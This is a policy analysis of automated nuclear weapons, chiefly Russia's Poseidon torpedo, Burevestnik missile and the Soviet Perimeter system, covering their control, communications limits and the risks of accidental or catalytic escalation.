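# Automated nuclear platforms: options for regulation and for responding to states that build them

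## What automated nuclear platforms are and why states want them

An automated nuclear platform is an uncrewed, nuclear-armed vehicle that performs some functions without human direction. Russia has gone furthest towards building such weapons. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered unmanned submarine that can carry a nuclear warhead. The Russian general staff said Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October, and Russia announced the Poseidon test on 29 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025).

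Nuclear forces have traditionally used both launch platforms and delivery vehicles. A launch platform is the submarine, aircraft or ground launcher that releases a nuclear weapon, and it can normally return from patrol. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target, and it does not return. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that launch platforms have historically had people aboard. Much of human control has therefore rested with crews. Human control here means the requirement that a person make the decision to use a nuclear weapon and be able to carry it out or stop it. A bomber crew can wait, turn round or query an order, whereas an intercontinental missile cannot. The missile, however, takes only about half an hour to reach its target, and it is launched after the decision has been made.

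Horowitz and colleagues note that if an unmanned delivery vehicle can loiter after leaving its platform, waiting for permission to strike, its launch no longer has to mean that an attack is coming. A government could launch it in a crisis as a warning, or to keep it safe, and decide later whether to use it. An adversary who saw the launch would have to guess whether an attack was coming. The launch could therefore cause inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act worsens a conflict by crossing a line the actor did not recognise. A malfunction on patrol could cause accidental escalation, in which no one intended the act.

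Taken literally, the definition of an automated nuclear platform also covers an ordinary ballistic missile, since it carries no crew. The difference is that an automated platform operates away from base for days or months, so it has to keep itself running and remain under someone's command for that whole time. Neither problem arises during a missile's short flight.

### Movement, targets and the launch decision

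The word "autonomous" can refer to three separate functions of a weapon: moving, choosing a target, and deciding to launch (or, for a weapon already on patrol, to strike). A weapon can be fully automatic in one and entirely manual in another.

| System | Movement | Target selection | Decision to launch or strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ballistic missile | Automatic after launch | People, in advance | People |
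| Nuclear-armed drone aircraft (hypothetical) | Automatic or by remote pilot | People, unless designers give the aircraft the choice | People, through a radio link, backed by onboard rules |
| Poseidon | Automatic after release | No evidence that it picks its own | People order the release; control afterwards is uncertain |
| Burevestnik | Automatic after launch | Presumably people, in advance | People |
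| Perimeter | Not a weapon; its command rockets fly themselves | None; it triggers missiles that already have targets | Disputed |

Most automation of movement is old. Ballistic missiles steer by inertial sensors, sometimes with star sightings, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. After the Cold War, Russia stopped aiming its missiles at the United States in peacetime, but they reportedly revert to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan, so software would supply the target in an accidental launch.

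A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an unmanned nuclear bomber in the 2040s. With nobody aboard, the decision to strike would depend on a radio link and, if the link failed, on whatever instructions the aircraft carried. That weakens nuclear surety, the safeguards against unauthorised use, loss, theft and accidental detonation. Poseidon raises a similar problem once the crewed submarine carrying it has released it.

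Burevestnik is designed as a delivery vehicle. Its reported average speed is a little over 900 kilometres an hour, about that of an airliner, and its reactor frees it from the fuel limits of other cruise missiles. In principle it could circle for hours before attacking, though the general staff's description of the test dealt with distance and evasive manoeuvres. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that Russia would move towards deploying it, according to Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025). *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) had already discussed a probable deployment site that Eveleth found in satellite images, about 300 miles north of Moscow and near a national nuclear storage facility.

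DW's *Russia says it has tested nuclear-powered missile* (2025) describes doubts about the missile's reliability after an accident in 2019. Nilsen (2026), in *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* ("Russia prepares for a new Burevestnik test season"), mentions a suspicion that the missile leaves a radioactive trail in flight. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that both of the Il-976 aircraft Russia uses to track missile flights were on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, a possible sign of another launch.

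### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter belongs to nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or forbid nuclear use. It carries no warheads. Its job is to get a launch order to the surviving missiles after an attack has cut the ordinary lines. The most useful technical account is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, edited. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

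1. In a crisis the supreme commander issues a preliminary command, which connects the links through which a launch order would travel. The commander can also authorise the central command post or a reserve post to retaliate on its own.
2. Equipment confirms that the post has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. Seismic and other sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. If all these conditions hold, the post can issue the launch order with its own authorising codes.
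5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their local crews.

The evidence for the last step is good. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two missile launches, 40 minutes apart, that looked like routine tests. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) identified them as a rehearsal in which a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system. The article calls Perimeter "partially automatic".

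Sources disagree about whether a person has to take step 4. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) includes interviews with two well-placed Soviet witnesses who contradict each other. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set the system off and that nobody needed to push a button. He added that the system was off and was to be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, told Hines and colleagues that two of his superiors had approved the idea but that Marshal Akhromeev, evidently as chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

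Surikov's version seems stronger, because a designer has little reason to deny that his own invention went into service and the documents support his account. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites Soviet papers from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode, to be activated in a tense period with a warning to the adversary. The same papers show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Under the original plan, a post activated in advance would have launched the command rockets by itself unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The 2001 chapter links the refusal to a fear that the process might be impossible to halt.

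Horowitz and colleagues describe a version of Perimeter in which launch authority passes to duty officers in a bunker after a delay of roughly 15 minutes to an hour. Blair also describes a small team in the bunker, but says it carried out only "certain mechanical procedures" while machines did the rest. Perimeter's place on the third scale depends on how much freedom those officers would have had, which Podvig concedes is unknown.

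The Soviet Union told the United States nothing about Perimeter, though keeping a deterrent secret seems self-defeating. Former Soviet officers said the system was meant to steady their own leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway can wait out an ambiguous alarm.

### Second strike, and the reasons for removing crews

Perimeter protected second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This does not require most of the arsenal to survive. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, military planners expected to lose roughly 85 percent of their mobile missile launchers and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States with the rest. When every side has this capability, the result is strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first. A state that doubts its second-strike capability has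 a reason to fire before it loses its weapons, and its adversary knows this.

Several of the arguments for unmanned nuclear forces start from that doubt. The plainest concerns endurance. Pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while by 2019 unmanned aircraft had already made flights of 80. Horowitz and colleagues expected that a drone able to refuel in the air could stay up for several days, until lubricants or parts gave out. An enemy cannot destroy a bomber on the runway if it is in the air, and one that circles for days also gives leaders a visible signal to send. (They mention a record of 64 days for a refuelled aircraft as well, but a Cessna set it in 1958 with people in the cockpit, so it is poor evidence for taking people out.)

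Russia describes these weapons as a response to American investment in missile defence. Putin presented Poseidon this way in 2018, and Burevestnik was part of the same package, as Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025) explains. Russian leaders fear that long-range conventional weapons could destroy much of their arsenal in a first strike and that interceptors could then shoot down the surviving missiles. A weapon that travels under water, or flies low from an unexpected direction, avoids interceptors built to meet warheads falling from space. This is more a reason to find new routes to the target than to remove crews, since ordinary cruise missiles and torpedoes are already uncrewed. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a torpedo can reach only coastal targets, not inland command centres and missile fields, and they judge Poseidon's contribution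 to Russia's deterrent marginal.

Submarines carry the most secure part of most large arsenals because they are hard to find, but some analysts think they will become easier to find. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, expects cheap underwater drones coordinated by artificial intelligence to eventually locate and trail missile submarines, and advises the US military to assume this will happen. Baker concedes that the drones need better power supplies and sonar, and that sending data in real time from deep water is still a distant prospect. Horowitz and colleagues are more sceptical. A hunter has to detect a submarine, classify it, fix its position and hold the track until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. A disarming strike requires doing this to every submarine in the fleet at nearly the same moment. Small drones carry short-range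 sensors, so covering even a modest patch of ocean takes a great many of them. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument on the physics for now, but governments that fear such a threat will still plan for it.

*Drone Boomers*, a March 2016 article in International Affairs Review, argues that a submarine would be safer without a crew. Satellites are getting better at spotting submarines at shallow depth, and a crewed boat has to come up towards the surface at least every three months, while a crewless one could stay deep almost indefinitely. Staying deep would not protect it from a drone that follows at depth, however. Much of the extra safety would also depend on giving up real-time control. The article acknowledges that the very low frequency radio that reaches a deep submarine works in one direction and carries so little data that it can do hardly more than tell the boat to come up.

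Cost matters mainly to poorer nuclear states, which could use drones as a cheaper, longer-range substitute for crewed bombers. But cheap aircraft are also easier to shoot down, so a state that relied on them would have a less dependable second strike.

The last motive is distrust of military officers. A regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, proposed more broadly that authoritarian governments, which see people as weaknesses, would drift towards fully automated warfare. Soviet practice fits this idea poorly, because the state was authoritarian but spread nuclear authority among several people. According to the *Structure and Operations* chapter, a first strike required the supreme commander and the defence minister to order a false "missile attack" signal, which let the military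 leadership prevent the supreme commander from deciding alone.

### Do insecure states automate more?

Horowitz and colleagues summarize most of these motives in one claim, that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more risk it will accept from automation. Automation carries some risk of an accident whichever state adopts it. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little by taking that risk, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders at the start of a war may think the risk is worth taking. They present this as a general tendency and expect it to take different forms, including faster automated warning, long-endurance platforms and more automatic launch procedures.

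Russia fits the claim well today, since its two new weapons respond to fears about missile defence, though Lewis and Eveleth also point to bureaucratic politics to explain Burevestnik. The Soviet Union fits less well. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively, whereas Podvig thinks the military was fairly confident that enough missiles would survive. Whichever is right, the Soviet leadership rejected a proposal for an automatic trigger during some of the tensest years of the Cold War, even though insecurity may have prompted the proposal.

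For China, the evidence in the 2019 paper points to a milder kind of automation. Chinese officials worried most that their warning systems would miss a sudden attack, while American officials worried more about false alarms. China was investing in AI decision aids partly so that its forces could recognise an attack sooner. This is what we would expect if the claim is right, but such aids are far from an unmanned launch platform. China had also made up for part of its weakness without automation. Its submarines must pass through narrow straits before they can threaten the whole of the United States, but its mobile land-based missiles can already do so.

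North Korea ought to be the strongest case, with a small arsenal and far more powerful enemies. In 2019 there was little evidence beyond a report that it might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea, which would not be a nuclear explosion. Since then, its nuclear forces law of September 2022 has called for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, and from March 2023 its state media announced tests of Haeil, an underwater drone that they describe as a nuclear weapon. "Automatic" in the law could mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine, and a state media announcement is weak evidence that a weapon works. Both moves are still in the direction the claim predicts.

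The United States, which has the most confidence in its submarines, has shown the least interest in automated nuclear platforms. A 2013 Air Force planning document expressed doubt that unmanned aircraft would ever get the nuclear mission, and in 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force said of the new B-21 that he liked having a "man in the loop". But Washington has also feared losing its leaders. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are close to Perimeter's. The United States gave the decision to officers, whereas Soviet designers had proposed giving it to sensors, though the better evidence suggests that Moscow also ended up relying on officers. Doubt about its second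 strike can lead a state to delegate to people as readily as to machines, so the insecurity claim alone does not predict which it will choose.

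## Russia's Poseidon and what is known about its control

Officers control Poseidon's release from a crewed submarine, but it is unclear whether anyone controls the weapon after that, when it can travel for days on its own. Most of the public information comes from Russian officials and commentators, who have an interest in making the weapon sound formidable.

### From a television leak to sea trials

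Soviet designers considered a giant thermonuclear torpedo in the 1950s as another way to deliver a heavy warhead, according to Izvestia's *Под шум боя* ("Under the noise of battle", 2026), which the Chinese news site ifeng published in translation. The Rubin design bureau in St Petersburg and the Makeyev missile centre began preliminary work on Poseidon around 1990. Work on prototypes started in the mid-2000s. The rescue ship Zvezdochka and the experimental submarine Sarov took them to sea.

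The public learned of the project in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV broadcast a slide describing a system called Status-6. Its stated purpose was to destroy important economic sites on an enemy's coast and contaminate wide areas, making them unusable for a long time. The US Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 listed a Russian "undersea autonomous torpedo" with nuclear propulsion and intercontinental range. On 1 March 2018 Putin confirmed that the weapon existed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he said it was meant for aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets, and would rely on speed, depth, manoeuvrability and quietness to reach them.

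The test that Putin announced on 29 October 2025 took place the day before. A submarine launched the vehicle with a booster motor, and the vehicle's reactor then started and ran for a time, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims*. Putin said this was the first time Poseidon had travelled on nuclear power, but gave no location or other details, Newsday reported. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has since stated that Russia tested the system in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The agency's statement is good evidence that a test happened, but not of the vehicle's speed, depth or range.

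Two submarines matter to the programme. Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile submarine 184 metres long, entered service in 2022 and has carried Poseidon into Arctic waters for testing. Khabarovsk is the first submarine Russia has built for the weapon. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives its history. Construction began in July 2014, and the navy expected the boat in 2020. The shipyard launched it on 1 November 2025, three days after Putin's announcement. Russian military blogs reported that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026, but neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage.

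Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will go to the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a facility for the weapon. Work on a second boat, Orenburg, began in 2025, and Nilsen expects it to serve with the Northern Fleet. Russia plans a third, but it is not clear that construction has begun.

### Is any Poseidon deployed?

Poseidon is probably not yet on combat duty. On 26 July 2026 Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that it was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards finishing the work and putting it on combat duty, the state news site Vesti reported. He would have little reason to say this if the weapon were already on duty.

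Several headlines have overstated Russia's progress in deploying Poseidon. *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (Aris, 2026) claims deployment in its title, but the article reported the launch of Khabarovsk, which had not yet been to sea. *Гроза океанов напугала Запад* ("Terror of the oceans has frightened the West"; Argumenty i Fakty, 2026) reports in its headline that Khabarovsk has strengthened the fleet, but its summary puts the boat's entry into service at the end of 2026.

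Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian civic movement that supports the navy, told a maritime forum in October 2026 that Russia has Poseidon and that the submarine Belgorod carries it, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. But Maltsev was not speaking as a naval commander, and Belgorod's role in testing would explain his remark. The military analyst Dmitry Kornev told Izvestia that Belgorod, which has several launchers for the weapon, was probably conducting the current tests and would probably finish them before Poseidon reached the operational fleet. Russia might be able to arm a test vehicle in an emergency, but that would be very different from keeping weapons on regular patrol.

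Izvestia expected the navy to receive Khabarovsk within one or two years, and the experts it consulted expected the first Poseidons on duty before 2030. Those dates seem more likely than the end of 2026, which would leave about four months for the sea trials of the first boat in a new class. They also fit an older outside estimate in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019), which expected deployment in 2027 or later, by which time New START, whose definitions did not cover Poseidon, would have expired. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* is more doubtful and judges the weapon unlikely to become operational within its forecast period.

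Delays elsewhere in Russia's arsenal suggest that the later dates are more likely. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) found in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that the modernisation of Russian missiles and bombers was well behind schedule. In May 2026, the Sarmat intercontinental missile, which Russia first planned to introduce in 2018, made its first known successful flight in four years.

### Size, speed, depth and yield

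Few of the published specifications come with evidence. Some of the boldest come from Alexei Leonkov, a Russian military commentator whose claims Vesti reported in August 2026. Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026) reports that Western analysts think Russia is probably exaggerating what Poseidon can do. UNITED24 Media, which is Ukrainian and therefore not neutral, says experts question Poseidon's speed and guidance.

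| Property | Reported figure | Conflict or doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 24 m (Nilsen); about 20 m (Izvestia) | The two reports differ by about a fifth |
| Diameter | Up to 2 m (Izvestia) | Little dispute |
| Top speed | 60–70 knots (Izvestia); 200 km/h, or 108 knots (Leonkov) | Experts question the speed, according to UNITED24 Media |
| Depth | About 1,000 m (Nilsen, Leonkov) | Putin gave no depth for the 2025 test |
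| Range | 10,000 km (Nilsen, Leonkov); almost unlimited (Izvestia) | Depends on a reactor whose first known run under way was in 2025 |
| Yield | Well above that of Sarmat (Putin) | Putin gave no number |

The speed Leonkov gives, 108 knots, is the hardest to believe. The power needed to push a body through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 108 knots takes about 3.7 times as much power as 70 knots, and all of it would have to come from a reactor that Putin describes as 100 times smaller than those on submarines. Seventy knots, the figure Horowitz and colleagues use, is already about twice the speed of a fast submarine.

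Poseidon could travel at its maximum depth for only part of an attack on New York, because the sea is less than 200 metres deep for roughly the last 100 miles before the harbour.

Putin's comparison with Sarmat leaves Poseidon's yield very uncertain, partly because Sarmat carries several warheads and he did not say whether Poseidon's yield exceeds that of one warhead or all of them combined. Outside guesses start at about 2 megatons, and early press speculation went as high as 100 megatons.

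### The radioactive tsunami

Russian media have long reported that Poseidon would explode near a coast and flood it with a radioactive tsunami. The analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that a retaliatory strike would send a tsunami over everything on an enemy's coast. Maltsev gave a figure of 200 metres, which Sputnik's text describes as the reach of a "shock wave". The figure is presumably the height of the water, since a nuclear shock wave would travel much farther than that.

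A 200-metre wave could not reach a city like New York. Waves break when their height approaches about four-fifths of the depth of the water, so a wave that size would break in water less than about 250 metres deep, and the water off New York is that deep only beyond the continental shelf. Waves from an explosion also shrink quickly. When the United States set off a bomb of about 20 kilotons under water at Bikini Atoll in 1946, the waves were about 29 metres high at a distance of 300 metres but less than 3 metres high at 3.7 kilometres. Waves from an earthquake lose much less height as they cross an ocean, because the earthquake moves a vast stretch of seabed at once and makes very long waves.

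The American and New Zealand militaries tried to make tsunamis with conventional explosives in 1944 and 1945 but never completed a weapon. Even without causing a tsunami, a warhead that exploded inside a harbour would destroy the port and much of the surrounding city through blast, heat and local flooding, though it would probably destroy more if it exploded in the air.

Radioactive contamination is a more plausible threat than a giant wave. At Bikini, contaminated spray settled on the target ships, and the US Navy gave up cleaning most of them. An underwater explosion close to shore would throw up a similar cloud, and how much of it reached the city would depend on the wind. Contamination also better matches the purpose stated on the 2015 slide.

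### How long an attack would take

At 70 knots, a vehicle covers 1,680 nautical miles a day. Horowitz and colleagues put the journey from Bear Island, at the western edge of the Barents Sea, to New York at 4,000 miles and 57 hours. At 70 knots, that time is correct if the miles are nautical. If they are ordinary miles, the journey takes about 50 hours, still more than two days.

The table treats their distances as nautical miles and adds a Pacific route because Khabarovsk is going to the Pacific Fleet. The Pacific distance is the approximate length of the shortest path.

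| Route | Nautical miles | At 30 knots | At 70 knots | At 108 knots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear Island to New York | 4,000 | 133 hours | 57 hours | 37 hours |
| Kamchatka to San Francisco | 3,300 | 110 hours | 47 hours | 31 hours |
| Denmark Strait to New York | 2,900 | 97 hours | 41 hours | 27 hours |
| Near Bermuda to New York | 750 | 25 hours | 11 hours | 7 hours |

The 30-knot column may be more realistic for a vehicle trying to stay hidden. At 30 knots, the vehicle needs about 8 percent of the power it would need at 70 knots and makes much less noise. The journey from the Barents Sea takes five and a half days at that speed. In his 2018 speech, Putin promised that the weapon would be both fast and quiet, but the analyst H. I. Sutton, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, disputes that it would be particularly quiet.

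The crew could shorten the journey by releasing Poseidon closer to its target, but the carrier would then have to cross the ocean at perhaps 30 knots and leave the waters where the Russian navy can best protect it. The attack would take seven hours even at Leonkov's speed and from as near as Bermuda, compared with about half an hour for a ballistic missile.

### How water blocks radio

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave entering it drives currents that absorb the wave's energy. The wave's strength falls to about 37 percent of its initial value over a distance called the skin depth. In ordinary seawater, this distance in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz.

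No practical radio transmitter on land could reach Poseidon at its claimed maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Submarines usually receive orders at very low frequency. At 20,000 hertz the skin depth is about 1.8 metres, so a strong transmitter can reach an antenna perhaps 10 or 20 metres down. Russia also has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at about 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres. It can reach submarines at a depth of a hundred metres or more, but it takes minutes to send a few characters. At 1,000 metres, or about 36 skin depths, less than one part in a million billion of this signal's strength is left.

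There are several ways round this, and each has a price:

- The vehicle could rise at set times to listen. If it did so every six hours while travelling at 70 knots, it would cover 420 nautical miles between one chance to hear an order and the next.
- It could trail a long antenna or a buoy near the surface. It would probably have to slow down to do so, and the buoy might give it away.
- It could listen for sound, which travels thousands of kilometres in the deep ocean. Sound takes about 80 minutes to cover 4,000 nautical miles and carries very little data over such distances. Other navies would hear the signal, and the vehicle's own noise at high speed could drown it out.
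- If it were waiting at a fixed place on the seabed, a cable from shore could carry orders to it until it left.

Horowitz and colleagues note that underwater links generally have short range and low data rates, and that longer-range links depend on relays at the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. Low-frequency radio works in only one direction, so a government that used it to recall Poseidon would not know whether the vehicle had received the order unless it came up and replied.

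### Recall, evasion and choice of target

Human control over Poseidon is strongest before its release. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it is believed that three people hold the briefcases that can authorise Russian nuclear use, and that an order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. These rules presumably cover Poseidon, and the carrier's crew would then have to carry out the order.

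Russia does not appear to have said publicly whether it can recall a Poseidon after release. Recall is physically possible, but only if the designers gave the vehicle a way to receive signals and accepted some loss of speed or concealment. Russia might also have programmed the weapon to stop or disarm itself if an expected signal fails to arrive, or to continue without it. If Russia lost its transmitters in a war, the first setting would halt the attack and the second would let it proceed. Nothing public indicates which one Russia would choose.

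This question would be more pressing if Russia used Poseidon in the way Boltenkov described. According to Izvestia, the weapon could wait at some point in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports that Russia had developed a seabed launcher for it, though the 1971 Seabed Treaty restricts where a state may put one. On such a mission, the crew would leave the weapon behind before anyone had decided to attack, and the order would then reach it through one of the links above. Boltenkov described a capability, and it is not clear that Russia plans to use the weapon this way.

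There is little evidence about whether Poseidon uses artificial intelligence. A Russian article of December 2016 suggested that Status-6 might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton disputed this and expected its route planning to be simple, reliable and fairly direct. Leonkov later claimed that Poseidon can follow complicated routes, but that would not require AI, because engineers could program such routes in advance, as they do for cruise missiles. Sutton's view is more plausible for a weapon that has to work for days without maintenance, though older technology could easily follow a few fixed rules for turning away from a detected threat.

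Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could choose its own target. Leonkov's statement that each Poseidon can receive a specific target also suggests that it does not choose its own. Assigning a port as the target is simple, since a port does not move and the warhead is so large that a navigation error of a kilometre or two would matter little.

Putin has also named carrier groups as targets, but a carrier sailing at 30 knots can move 210 nautical miles in the seven hours a Poseidon would take to travel 490 nautical miles at 70 knots. To hit the carrier, the vehicle would need updates on its position along the way or would have to search for it. Ordinary torpedoes have homed in on the sound of ships for decades, but only over a few miles and after a crew has identified the target. If Poseidon has a long-range role against ships, it either has a better communications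 link than anyone has described or does some of its own target selection. The role may also be mostly a claim.

### What Poseidon adds to Russia's deterrent

Khabarovsk uses a shortened hull from the Borei class of ballistic missile submarines, so the two make a fair comparison. The Congressional Research Service counts 192 missiles on 12 Russian submarines, or 16 each. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that these missiles carry about 704 warheads, or nearly 60 per boat. Khabarovsk would carry six Poseidons, which are far slower and could reach only the coast. Three such boats would carry 18 Poseidons, equal to about 1 percent of the roughly 1,796 strategic warheads Russia already deploys.

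The best argument for Poseidon is still that it would insure Russia against missile defence. If American interceptors could stop nearly all the missiles that survived a first strike, a few weapons arriving by sea would be useful. Horowitz and colleagues object that Poseidon cannot reach inland targets. Their objection is strong if deterrence requires Russia to threaten the full range of those targets, but weaker if the likely loss of New York and Los Angeles is enough to deter an American president, as it may well be. They accept a version of this point for other pairs of countries, where more of the important targets lie on the coast. However, no American defence can currently stop hundreds of warheads, so the danger Russia would be insuring against is still distant.

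Poseidon's ability to guarantee retaliation also depends on its carrier submarines surviving a first strike. Izvestia's experts say Russia needs at least one carrier on patrol at all times, and they expect it to build more for that reason. One submarine in the Pacific and one in the north could not keep that up for long, because submarines spend much of their lives in maintenance and training. When both were in port, they and their weapons would be easy targets.

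Melamed and Rusten ask whether Poseidon is a stabilising second-strike weapon or a "first-strike decapitation system", meant to kill an enemy's leaders before they can respond. Its slowness makes it poorly suited to decapitation. Leonkov expects Russia to use it after an exchange of nuclear strikes because it takes so long to arrive. A Poseidon waiting undetected near an American port would be more worrying because it could destroy the port with little warning, but it still could not reach missile silos or submarines on patrol. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, testified in 2025 that Russia's new weapons, "if fielded", would make it harder to detect and identify an incoming attack.

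Poseidon is also badly suited to a limited nuclear strike on land. A state that uses one nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping a war wants to avoid massive retaliation, and destroying a coastal city would invite it. Horowitz and colleagues think the weapon could matter more at sea, where Russia might use it against a fleet without killing civilians on land. Fear of such an attack might restrain the United States and its allies, or lead them to promise a nuclear response in kind. Attacking a fleet would require Poseidon to find moving ships, the least certain of the capabilities Russia claims.

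Russia may be building Poseidon mainly for reasons other than military usefulness. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige, parity with the United States and fear of missile defence among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, and that Putin seemed more interested in testing Poseidon and Burevestnik than concerned about this decline.

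## How an unmanned nuclear weapon on patrol could cause or prolong a war

A weapon that adds little to deterrence can still start a war if its owner loses control of it. No state is publicly known to have kept an unmanned nuclear weapon on a long patrol, so nobody knows how often one would go wrong. The evidence comes from accidents with other machines, and the rest of the argument is reasoning about how governments would react. Much of that reasoning comes from Horowitz and two colleagues, one of whom, Velez-Green, had already opposed unmanned nuclear bombers in CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016).

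### Lost links, navigation errors and capture

An equipment fault on a nuclear-armed drone aircraft could move two governments towards war. Suppose the drone stops answering its operators. At first they cannot tell whether it has crashed, an enemy is jamming it or a radio has failed. The software follows its instructions for a lost link, which would probably be to fly home. If the fault has also damaged the navigation system, the drone may fly into another country instead. Officers there see a nuclear-capable aircraft that neither replies nor turns back. They may shoot it down, or take it for the start of an attack and put their own forces on alert. The drone's owner then has to decide what that alert means.

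The United States lost an RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone in Iran in 2011, and Iranian television soon showed it largely intact. Iran said its engineers had taken over the drone by feeding it false navigation signals, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues cite the case as evidence that encrypted links and instructions to return home cannot guarantee control. American officials reportedly considered a mission to recover or destroy the drone, but decided the risk of a clash with Iran was too great. If the drone had carried a nuclear warhead, they would have found it much harder to leave it there.

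Navigation can also fail without enemy interference. In 2007 a software fault made eight American F-22 fighters lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. The pilots got back by following their tanker aircraft. An unmanned vehicle would have no crew to improvise like that, and a shared software fault could disable a whole fleet at the same place.

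A vehicle under water has no satellite signal to correct its position, as Geopolitical Monitor's *Russia's Poseidon UUV* points out. It has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the errors build up unless it comes up for a satellite fix or matches the seabed to a map. If the estimate drifted by one nautical mile a day, the vehicle would be about 60 nautical miles off course after a two-month patrol, far enough to put it inside another country's waters.

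In October 1981 a crewed Soviet submarine strayed into Swedish waters and ran aground near a naval base. Its captain blamed faulty navigation. Swedish investigators detected uranium and concluded that the boat was probably carrying nuclear torpedoes. Being able to question the captain helped the Swedes end the affair peacefully after ten days. A government that found an unmanned weapon off one of its ports would have no crew to question and might reasonably suspect that the weapon was there on purpose.

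Capturing the weapon would create a new dispute, because the finder would want to study the warhead and control system and the owner would want to stop that, if necessary by sending ships. Sinking would not end the dispute, because the weapon might still be recovered. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a Soviet submarine from about 5,000 metres, five times Poseidon's claimed maximum depth.

### Hacking and attacks by a third party

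Any computerised weapon can be hacked, but a crew can disconnect a system that starts to behave abnormally. Horowitz and colleagues note that an unmanned vehicle has nobody aboard to disable it or cut power to critical equipment. An intruder could enter through the communications link or, if there is no link, through maintenance software before the vehicle leaves base. Isolation is not a complete defence, since the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant reached computers with no internet connection.

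States would probably hack an opponent's nuclear command system if they could. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. War games are weak evidence about real leaders, who have far more to lose, but these suggest that hacking could lead to war because a side that thinks its enemy can no longer retaliate has less reason to hold back.

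The intruder might also want two other countries to fight each other. Strategists call this a catalytic war, and with an unmanned weapon it could unfold as follows:

1. A third party gains control of a vehicle that belongs to country A.
2. It sends the vehicle to attack country B.
3. Investigators in B trace the wreckage or the fallout to A's weapons programme, and they are right about where the weapon came from.
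4. A's government says that someone hacked the vehicle, which it would also say if it were guilty.
5. B's leaders have to decide whether to retaliate before they can find out more.

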